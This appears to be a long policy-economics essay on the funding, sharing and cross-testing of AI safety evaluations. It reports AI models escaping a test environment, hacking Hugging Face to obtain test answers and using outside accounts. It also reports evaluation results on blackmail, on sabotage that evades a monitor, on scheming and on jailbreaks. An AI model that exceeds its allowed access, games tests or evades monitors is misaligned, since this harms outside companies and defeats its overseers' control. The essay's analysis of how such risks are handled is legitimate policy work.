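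That library, Inspect Evals, shows where the harm begins. It is a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, and Arcadia Impact maintains it under contract to AISI. In September 2025 the maintainers appealed for $50,000, although their users included AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. They had asked AISI for enough money to go from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to 3, and got enough for 1.2. They had about two thirds of the engineering hours they needed just to answer contributors and fix bugs promptly. Users who didn't trust the tests were each checking them separately, which a shared library should make unnecessary.

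Writing the software may be a best-shot task, but maintaining it is much closer to a sum, because every hour of checking and repair helps. The appeal reached its target with other people's philanthropic money. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, allotted $10,000 from a grant-making budget, and the researcher Neel Nanda supplied the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over. The full amount raised would barely buy one of the undisclosed software flaws that EquiStamp priced.

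The library grew despite the shortage, from more than 90 tests at the time of the appeal to more than 200 by June 2026. But wider use makes poor upkeep more dangerous. If AISI, METR and Apollo all use the same software and it has an unnoticed error, they may all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation.

### A safety test that harmed an outsider

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The test environment was supposed to keep the models off the open internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke into its systems to get them. No human had told them to attack another company. They also used accounts on four other services.

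According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then worked round the clock, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced passwords and access keys, and brought in outside investigators. The company also advised users to replace their access keys. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards against misuse couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker, so Hugging Face used a model that it could run on its own computers.

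OpenAI also lost training time. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Losses like these give a developer its own reason to contain a model, but they don't compensate anybody else. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when Jacobs reported the request in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

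Inside OpenAI, this was a weakest-link failure. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't using it on this test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The stronger safeguards on OpenAI's public products didn't help here. Likewise, across the industry, careful testing at Anthropic and Google can't make up for a model that gets out of OpenAI.

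Between OpenAI and Hugging Face, however, the best-shot rule fits better. Varian imagines a city behind several walls, of which only the highest matters. The models had to get through OpenAI's containment and then Hugging Face's defences, and either could have stopped them. In such cases each side may leave the work to the other. But Hugging Face has to defend against every attacker and can't know when a developer is running a dangerous test, whereas OpenAI knew it was running one and already had monitoring software. Varian's model would place liability on the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, which was probably OpenAI.

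The law professor Gabriel Weil also favours strict liability, comparing AI developers to people who keep wild animals. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil argued that negligence would be hard to prove. A victim would have to show what reasonable care is in a field where developers can't verify whether their own models are safe, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Weil wrote this in July, before OpenAI admitted in August that existing monitors weren't running, which gives a victim a more definite failure to cite. Full compensation could also give victims less reason to take precautions, as in Varian's weakest-link case, though Hugging Face would still have to guard against human hackers. A more serious limit, which Weil acknowledges, is that liability stops deterring a developer once the possible damage exceeds what it could pay.

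A legal advocacy group sued OpenAI on 29 September, though Hugging Face itself did not. The group accused OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" and asked a California court to forbid further break-ins (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI called the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

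The breach also shows that a test can do harm, though most arguments for shared testing assume that another test can only help. Suppose a hacking test is worth $3 million to a developer after costs, but has a 1 percent chance of causing outsiders $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so nobody should run the test without a monitor. A monitor costing $1 million would remove the danger and leave a test worth $2 million. But a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the damage earns $3 million without the monitor and $2 million with it. A larger fund for testing would make matters worse unless it also paid for containment. Sharing access also adds risk, because a model with its safeguards removed could escape from any outside tester that receives it.

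Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, but OpenAI said it had checked the environment and that the models used previously unknown flaws. Either way, the damage happened before any release. After the breach, Axios quoted Hobbhahn as saying that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm in training or internal tests.

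### Why safe AI is not like asteroid defence

*Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace 2016), published by the research group AI Impacts, was an early attempt to sort the parts of AI safety by these rules. It used the economist Scott Barrett's scheme, which has a category for each of Hirshleifer's three rules and adds "mutual restraint", where countries must all refrain from something, and "coordination", where they must all do something the same way. Grace was writing about governments building superintelligent AI. She classed the technical problem of making it safe, taken by itself, as a "single best effort" good, like defence against asteroids. She classed not seizing the benefits for one country as mutual restraint.

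The comparison with asteroids works for discovering a safety method but not for using it. Once one country deflects an asteroid, everybody is safe, including countries that did nothing. But a method for containing AI models protects people only from the models of developers that use it. The technical work of testing therefore belongs in several of Barrett's categories.

| Testing task | How contributions mostly combine |
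|---|---|
| Writing test software or inventing a method | Best shot |
| Maintaining tests and searching for ways past safeguards | Sum |
| Containing models during dangerous tests | Weakest link |
| Repairing a known weakness in every developer's models | Weakest link |
| Not training on a published benchmark | Mutual restraint |
| Reporting results in a comparable form | Coordination |

Grace's label is most seriously wrong for containment and repair, because Barrett thinks agreements are often difficult to enforce for weakest-link goods but not normally for best-shot ones. AISI could publish Inspect without any developer's permission, but it can't switch on the monitors inside a company's own tests.

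## Sharing findings with competitors

When a developer finds a weakness that its competitors' models probably share, it has to decide whether to tell them. They can't repair the weakness until they know about it. Sharing the finding takes little staff time compared with the testing that produced it, so the main drawback is commercial.

### When sharing pays

A developer gains by sharing a finding if

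R + B > L + K,

where R is the value of what competitors give it in return, B is the benefit to its reputation, L is the profit it loses because a competitor has become stronger, and K is the expected cost of leaks. R includes only what the developer receives because it shared. If competitors would send their findings anyway, R is zero, however useful those findings are.

Suppose a developer discovers a trick that gets past most models' safeguards. If it tells its competitors, they will send it a finding worth $3 million in return, and it will get credit worth $0.5 million. It will also lose $2 million in sales, because a competitor can repair its model quietly instead of suffering a public failure. A 5 percent chance of a leak costing $10 million adds an expected loss of $0.5 million. The developer gains $3.5 million and loses $2.5 million, so it should share. If the competitors would have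 sent their finding regardless, sharing gains it only $0.5 million for the same loss, so it should keep quiet.

L can be negative, because a competitor's accident may make customers and legislators distrust every AI company. B can also be negative, because sharing a finding can mean admitting an embarrassing mistake to competitors. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A prompt private warning about such an accident would help other developers check their own test environments, but it would also reveal the company's mistake to them.

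Reports can leak even when a respected organisation handles them. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases from 2003 involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of software flaws. One security company cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing the company's reports to outsiders. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

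### Why spillovers discourage separate research

Economists had studied a similar problem in industrial research. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that sell the same product and do research to cut their costs. Firm i's cost per unit is

A − xᵢ − βxⱼ,

where A is the cost before any research, xᵢ is the saving from its own research, and xⱼ is the saving from its competitor's. The spillover parameter β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each firm's saving that the other gets for free. If β is 0.5, research that saves one firm $2 per unit saves the other $1. The firms choose how much research to do, and then how much to produce.

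Suppose each unit costs $30 to make before research, and the price starts at $60 and falls by $1 for every million units the two firms sell. Research that saves x dollars per unit costs x² million dollars. The table shows how many dollars per unit each firm's own research saves.

| Spillover β | Firms choose research separately | Firms choose research jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
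| 1 | 4.3 | 12.0 |

When the firms choose their research levels separately, a larger spillover discourages research because each firm's work also strengthens its competitor. When they choose jointly, each considers how its research affects the other's profit. A firm's research lowers its own costs, which hurts the other firm, but the spillover also lowers the other firm's costs, which helps it. These effects cancel when the spillover, β, is 0.5. Above that, the help is greater, so joint planning leads to more research than separate planning. The firms also produce more, which benefits their customers, provided they still compete on sales.

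When little of a firm's research spills over to its competitor, joint planning reduces research, because each firm holds back to avoid taking the other's customers. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected an inequality they had printed the wrong way round, showing that firms come closer to the socially best amount of research by planning separately when the spillover rate β is 0.4 or less. So the model supports joint safety research mainly where the results would spread anyway. They expected general research to spread more than work on a specific product, which suggests that a broad method for detecting deception is a better candidate for joint funding than a repair to one company's model.

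The model takes β as given, but a developer with a list of tricks for getting past safeguards can choose whether to share it. Suppose each of the two firms in the example has already found a different way to save $6 per unit, and sharing it costs nothing. The table shows their profits in millions of dollars, with A's first, before subtracting past research spending.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
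|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 196, 196 | 100, 256 |
| **A keeps quiet** | 256, 100 | 144, 144 |

Whatever the other firm does, each firm does better by keeping its finding to itself, yet both would be better off if both shared than if neither did. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the common-tests example, even though sharing takes no money or effort. A simultaneous swap would solve it, because neither firm could get the other's finding without giving its own. Swaps are harder to arrange for safety findings, because a developer can't promise to discover something equally useful next month.

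### Whether sharing reduces security spending

A firm may refuse to share findings even if it loses nothing when a competitor gets stronger. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, deliberately left competition out of their main model. Each firm loses a fixed amount if hackers break in, whatever happens to the other firm, and spends on security to make a break-in less likely. When a firm shares information, part of its security spending also protects the other firm.

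In the simplest version, protection received from the other firm is a perfect substitute for a firm's own. If each firm would spend $10 million alone, and half of what each spends also protects the other, then each spends $6.7 million and receives $3.3 million worth of protection from the other. Both are as secure as before at two thirds of the cost. In more general versions, sharing can make a firm more or less secure, but it always lowers the sum of the firm's spending and expected losses.

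If each firm chooses how much to share before either decides how much to spend, both end up sharing nothing and spending $10 million each. If A stops sharing while B continues, B has to spend the full $10 million on its own protection. Half of that also protects A, so A needs to spend only $5 million, instead of the $6.7 million it spends when both share. B has the same incentive to withhold. If B already shares nothing, A gains nothing by sharing, so even a trivial cost would stop it from doing so.

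Gordon and colleagues suggest that an association could charge each member for the other members' losses, minus a fixed rebate. A member that withheld a useful warning would then pay for any losses that resulted. The association would have to verify every loss and estimate what the losses should have been, which would be hard for a rare biological risk.

Gal-Or and Ghose reach almost the opposite conclusion. In their main model, when one firm shares more or spends more on security, the other responds by doing more of both. The difference arises because customers trust firm B's product more when firm A shares its findings, so B can raise its price. A can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. Sharing also increases the risk that news of A's security failures leaks, so A shares only some of its information.

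In this model, large firms gain more from sharing because they sell more and so benefit more from extra demand. Firms with similar products also gain more, because they benefit most when sharing weakens price competition. Both firms share more if one can commit first, because it knows the other will follow. Even so, they share less than is best for society.

The two models make different assumptions about what a firm gains when its competitor becomes more secure. Gordon and colleagues assume that the more protection a firm receives, the less it gains from buying its own. They note that if received protection made a firm's own spending more productive, sharing would increase spending. Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on sharing making customers more willing to buy. If sharing drives customers away, no firm shares. The incentive also weakens if sharing cuts a competitor's cost per unit, because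 the competitor can then charge less. If that saving is large enough, one firm shares less when the other shares more, which is closer to the free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model.

For most findings about dangerous misuse, Gordon and colleagues' assumptions seem to fit developers' situation better. A developer that receives a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) no longer needs to pay its own staff to find it. Few customers will pay more because a competitor's model now refuses to help with a biological weapon. Gal-Or and Ghose's assumptions fit better for attacks that steal business customers' data, since a bank may put off buying any AI agent until it believes the whole industry can prevent such attacks.

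### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

In March 2025 all the FMF's members signed an agreement to share findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including information about who may be responsible.
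- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, hacking, or operating without human control.

Sharing probably harms a company's business more in some of these categories than in others. Competitors learn little about a company's products from its warning about a hacker. They might learn more from a report on a dangerous capability, such as what an unreleased model can do and perhaps that a certain training method works.

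The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tries to reduce the competitive disadvantage of sharing findings by limiting what recipients may do with the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security, including improving safeguards, designing tests, and training a model to close a known safety gap. These limits help, but they can't make a company's engineers forget that a competitor's model has done something they thought impossible.

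Only members can use the channel, which makes it a club good, and the FMF says it keeps exchanges confidential and protects intellectual property. Sharing is voluntary, and the FMF's published descriptions don't make access conditional on contributing. So a member might receive everyone else's findings while sending none, and the others would struggle to tell whether it had any to share.

Before the agreement, the FMF had tried briefing researchers at member companies on work that other members were publishing. The briefings covered jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and OpenAI's reports on threats. These contributions were easy to make, because a company gives away little by telling competitors about something it is making public.

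In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols during the agreement's first year. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling requests about biology or hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. In May it added that the shared information had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member companies.

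The FMF hasn't published how many findings members shared, which members shared them, how long they waited before sharing, or how many weaknesses the recipients fixed. Its description would be equally accurate whether six companies each sent one report a year or one a day. It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak secret, but publishing yearly totals for each category would help an attacker very little. Totals for each member would be more sensitive, because a company that honestly reported many flaws might look careless.

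The February report also announced plans to try voluntary sharing with companies outside the FMF, starting with other frontier developers. In May the FMF said it was still working on the expansion. Sharing with outsiders would help fix weaknesses that affect the whole industry, which matters because an attacker blocked by the six members can switch to a model from xAI or DeepSeek. But it would also give those companies less reason to join and pay dues. The FMF could ask them to contribute findings instead, which would arguably be worth more than another $500,000 a year.

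### Sharing intelligence about copying

The best-known use of the channel is to counter copying by distillation. On 6 April 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the FMF to detect copying attempts that broke their terms of service. Bloomberg Law also published the story, as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

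In this case, each company has a private interest in sharing. A copier that OpenAI blocks may open accounts with Anthropic, so a description of its behaviour is useful to both companies. The copier loses most from the exchange, and it is outside the group. L is therefore close to zero for OpenAI and may be negative, because cheap copies of Anthropic's models would also take customers from OpenAI.

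The exchange suggests that competitors can cooperate through the FMF when they have a common commercial opponent. It is weak evidence that they would report a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, because they would lose more by sharing that and much of the benefit would go to the public.

### When a report reaches only one company

Independent researchers also find flaws. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others, but the researcher may have tested only one model and may not know whom else to tell.

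In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers report a flaw to a single developer or to nobody. Some fear legal trouble, because a company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection. Many companies offer only an email address for reports, and those that pay for reports often pay only for security problems, which leaves out much of what a safety researcher might find.

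Suppose reporting a flaw takes $2,000 worth of a researcher's time per company, and only one company pays a reward, of $5,000. The researcher gains $3,000 by telling that company. Telling five others without a reward would cost the researcher $10,000, even if each of them valued the report at $50,000. The rewarded company could pass the report on cheaply, but it might prefer to be the only one with the fix.

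Under the proposal, researchers would fill in one standard form describing the flaw, the system, how to reproduce the flaw, and how often it occurs. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send the report to every affected developer, to companies that build on their models and, where relevant, to government agencies. The first company to learn of a flaw would therefore no longer decide whether its competitors were told. The center would publish the report after a delay to allow time for repairs. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who followed the rules.

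A centre for reporting flaws would be expensive to run well, because its staff would have to reject false reports and judge which models each flaw affects. Each developer would prefer that someone else pay for it. The centre would also hold details of many unrepaired flaws in one place, so a leak like CERT's could be very damaging. These problems justify tight security and short delays, but not relying on each researcher to guess whom to warn.

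Lau and colleagues report that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 to create voluntary reporting of AI safety incidents, and that the White House announced a clearing house called Gold Eagle the same month. Gold Eagle is for cybersecurity problems that AI discovers, mostly flaws in other software, so it's unclear whether it would cover a prompt that makes six chatbots give dangerous advice.

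### Safety research that developers keep private

Developers also choose whether to publish methods that would make everyone's models safer. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a company keeping important safety research private for commercial gain. A developer might want customers to see it as the only safe supplier, or expect an advantage if new laws require a method that only it has. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, to avoid questions about why it doesn't use the method.

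Most unpublished safety work probably has a more innocent explanation, according to the essay. Writing a good paper takes time that researchers could spend improving the next model, and many small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper. Some results would help competitors build more capable models as well as safer ones.

The evidence on how much safety research AI companies publish is anecdotal and mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk. Both could be right, since French-Owen said the company focused more on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. Another former employee, Steven Adler, reported resistance to publishing work that drew attention to existential risk. The Financial Times reported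 that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish, but weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it.

When a company keeps research private, other developers have to repeat it and may release less safe models in the meantime. Outside researchers also have to guess which problems the companies have already solved. The essay mentions a possible benefit of this secrecy, since each company has to maintain a safety team that understands its own methods. But this is a fairly expensive way to train staff, and a team could learn much of the same by reproducing published work.

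As one reader pointed out, customers have little reason to reward a developer for reducing catastrophic risks, so a developer gains little by withholding research that only helps prevent catastrophes. It has more reason to withhold a method that also prevents ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. Unfortunately, many methods for keeping models under control help prevent both catastrophes and ordinary failures.

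A closed channel is usually better than publication for hazardous findings such as working jailbreaks, because it warns developers without alerting attackers. The FMF says it also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

That argument doesn't apply to a method for making models more honest, unless the method would also help somebody do harm. It's also unclear whether the FMF's channel covers such methods. According to the essay, the published terms covered dangerous capabilities but didn't appear to require companies to share ways of controlling them. The February report's mention of "enhanced safety protocols" suggests that members have shared at least some defences, but outside researchers still can't use them or check whether they work.

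### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that exchange information must also consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge most others by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that even companies likely to win in court may avoid cooperating because they fear an investigation. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies some reassurance.

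The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies exchange or agree to do.

| Activity | Legal position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of attacks and defences | Usually low risk; a 2015 law exempts some sharing about cyber threats |
| Joint research | Courts weigh benefits and harms; a 1984 law can limit damages |
| Discussing release dates or the pace of development | Uncertain |
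| Agreeing to pause development | High risk, because a court may see it as restricting output |
| Exchanging prices or customer plans | High risk |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. Felstead thinks it might cover some research that AI developers share, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. Biological risks are harder to fit into a law about cybersecurity. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, can limit a successful antitrust plaintiff to its actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect an agreement to pause.

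Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. FMF members already say they share similar information. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year.

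OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters that month that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver to do so, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines. Miller also argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

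Current and former enforcers mostly agree that antitrust law allows legitimate safety collaboration, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said it therefore needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, the current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a proposed collaboration in advance. These assurances are useful, but they don't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

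Some AI companies have asked for much more than permission to share findings. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors whether existing law was good enough to deal with slowing or coordinating releases.

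The government can offer stronger protection under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors make voluntary agreements that serve national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less restrictive would work, and the companies must normally hold their planning meetings in public. The Trump administration has used this power for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. The process might suit a coordinated pause, but it is cumbersome for sharing a jailbreak that attackers could be using within a day.

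Antitrust law is a rather weak excuse for not sharing technical findings. The FMF designed its channel to comply with the law, and its members say they are using the channel. Legal uncertainty is a better excuse when a finding would reveal an unreleased model's abilities or when companies want to agree on how to respond to it. Regulators also have some reason to be wary, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's model firms gain from sharing partly by charging higher prices. A channel that kept useful safety information from smaller competitors could raise its own antitrust problem, so opening it to non-members might ease the FMF's legal concerns and make more models safe.

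## Letting a competitor test one's model

Competitors can also look for flaws in each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did so in the summer of 2025, and in 2026 they discussed a contract for more tests. Companies can withhold this help more easily than the benefit of a common fund, because they can refuse to test a competitor's model unless the competitor tests theirs.

### The 2025 exercise

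In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

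All six models were already on sale, so these weren't pre-deployment tests. Each company used the other's public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked dangerous requests to its own models. The tests therefore showed what the models themselves would do, which may differ from what a ChatGPT user would see. Access was slightly unequal, because OpenAI could read and quote the reasoning Claude writes before answering, while Anthropic couldn't run any test that depended on a model's private reasoning.

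Anthropic's main tool was an AI agent that played the user in long simulated conversations, which a Claude model then scored. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did badly on misuse. When background instructions encouraged them to comply, they gave detailed help with making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events, usually after a simple direct request. The reasoning model o3 matched or beat Anthropic's own best models on most tests, and it was the only one of the six that didn't struggle with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). But in invented scenarios designed to elicit blackmail, o3 resorted to it in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent.

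Anthropic's own models did worse than OpenAI's in a test of sabotage, because they managed much more often to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to general ability with Anthropic's testing software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between steps.

OpenAI tested whether Claude models and its own follow their instructions, resist jailbreaks, invent facts and scheme. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores at guarding a password hidden in their instructions. For jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the transcripts OpenAI blamed most of the gap on its automatic grader. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's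 reasoning models refused far less often but made more false statements. In 13 scheming scenarios, each run 100 times, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no overall difference between the two companies' models.

Both companies said they had learned something, but not much. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings generally matched problems it was already working on, but that some tests, such as those on whistleblowing, covered situations outside its usual tests. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its own tools. Each reported that a newer model did better on some of the problems, but neither showed that the exercise caused the improvement. OpenAI launched GPT-5 only about a month after the testing ended, so it had little time to change the model in response to the findings.

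OpenAI found the tests "straightforward to run", while Anthropic said that coordinating such tests takes "substantial logistical investment" and that it expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its testing. Anthropic thought publishing the test materials would help more developers.

### The 2026 draft contract

In September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had discussed a legally binding version of their 2025 exercise. They and their lawyers had worked on it earlier in 2026, according to a Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and would promise not to keep the other's data. Unreleased models were excluded, so this still wouldn't have been pre-deployment testing.

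Reports differ on what happened to the contract. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, wrote that the negotiations were continuing. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeated a podcast's account that the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Neither company appears to have announced a completed agreement by early December.

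Other cooperation has gone ahead. OpenAI disclosed its safety work with Anthropic and Google in September but gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). Two other arrangements involve independent assessors or auditors rather than competitors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

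We can only guess why the contract stalled. Ehsan suggests that a company's lawyers would see an immediate commercial cost and only a diffuse safety benefit. OpenAI's later behaviour gives this some support, because it was willing to give more access to organisations that don't sell competing models. Its four assessors can get source code, training data and, in Apollo's case, some unreleased models, which is far more than the draft contract offered Anthropic. But OpenAI was also under much more political pressure by November, and might have offered Anthropic more by then too.

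Another possibility is that the contract wasn't worth the trouble, since anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model. For example, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with the company Thinking Machines Lab to generate more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. According to Anthropic, they found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. For released models, a contract mainly adds relaxed filters and a contact at the other company.

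Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, made a more ambitious proposal in July. He suggested that leading developers review each other's models before release and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" Chinese companies as proposed participants. He also said his competitors hadn't accepted the idea, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. The reviews would be real pre-deployment testing and would require more from the participants.

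### What access costs a developer

A competitor that tests a model learns where the model fails, and might use this to win customers. It might also learn that the model can do something its own models can't. The competitor could discover much of this anyway if the model has been released, but access to an unreleased model also reveals what it can do and roughly when it will launch. As with findings shared through the FMF, a contract can limit how competitors use this knowledge but can't make them forget it.

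OpenAI and Anthropic fear that even independent assessors working inside their offices could take secrets to other developers, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. One proposed safeguard would stop an assessor from working inside two developers at once. When developers test each other's models, the testers already work for a competitor, so the nearest equivalent would be to keep them from working on their own company's models for some months. That would be hard on a company whose best testers also help to build its models.

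Distillation is another risk, because a tester receives thousands of answers that it could use to train its own model. The draft contract's ban on keeping data addresses this, but the other company couldn't easily check that the tester had deleted the data from its computers. The ban could also hinder testing, since a tester needs its transcripts to show that a flaw is real. The companies could solve this by leaving the transcripts with the developer of the tested model or with a third party.

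A limit on requests would be easier to enforce, because the developer can count them. The conversations behind Anthropic's misuse scores in 2025 contained at most about 26,000 replies from any one model, and a large paying customer may well receive more than that in a day. Distillation therefore looks like a weak reason to refuse to let a competitor test a released model, if the developer caps requests. It is a better reason to refuse access to an unreleased model, since the competitor could start copying it before it went on sale.

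The most ordinary burden is staff time. Anthropic built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6 percent of the conversations, almost certainly because the software presented the tools in an unfamiliar way. Staff at the testing company have to fix such problems, and staff at the other company have to answer questions. A contract can divide this work or have one side pay the other for it, but can't eliminate it. Shared testing software would reduce the work in later rounds.

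The last drawback is legal liability. If a competitor warns a developer in writing about a flaw and the developer releases the model anyway, a victim could use the warning in court. Ehsan reports Musk as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous". Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) reports that he saw this as an advantage of the scheme, because the threat of civil or criminal claims would make warnings harder to ignore. But the same threat gives companies a reason not to take part.

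Suppose a model has a flaw with a 10 percent chance of causing outsiders $100 million of damage, and repairing it would cost $4 million. A court would make the developer pay for the damage in 20 percent of cases if nobody had warned it of the flaw, and in 80 percent if somebody had. The developer therefore expects to pay $2 million if it isn't warned, and $8 million if it is warned and doesn't repair the flaw. Once warned, it would spend the $4 million on the repair. The warning prevents $10 million of expected damage but leaves the developer $2 million worse off, so the developer would rather not receive it.

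A confidentiality agreement between the two companies normally wouldn't stop a court from ordering them to hand over the warning. Changing the law to the strict liability that Weil favours could remove the advantage of not knowing about a flaw. The developer's expected bill without a warning would then be the full $10 million, so a warning that let it repair the flaw for $4 million would save it $6 million.

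The legal risk is also smaller than it seems if the developer intends to fix what testers find, since a record of prompt repairs is useful in court. Avoiding warnings doesn't prevent lawsuits either. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro.

### Is refusing to swap a kind of free riding?

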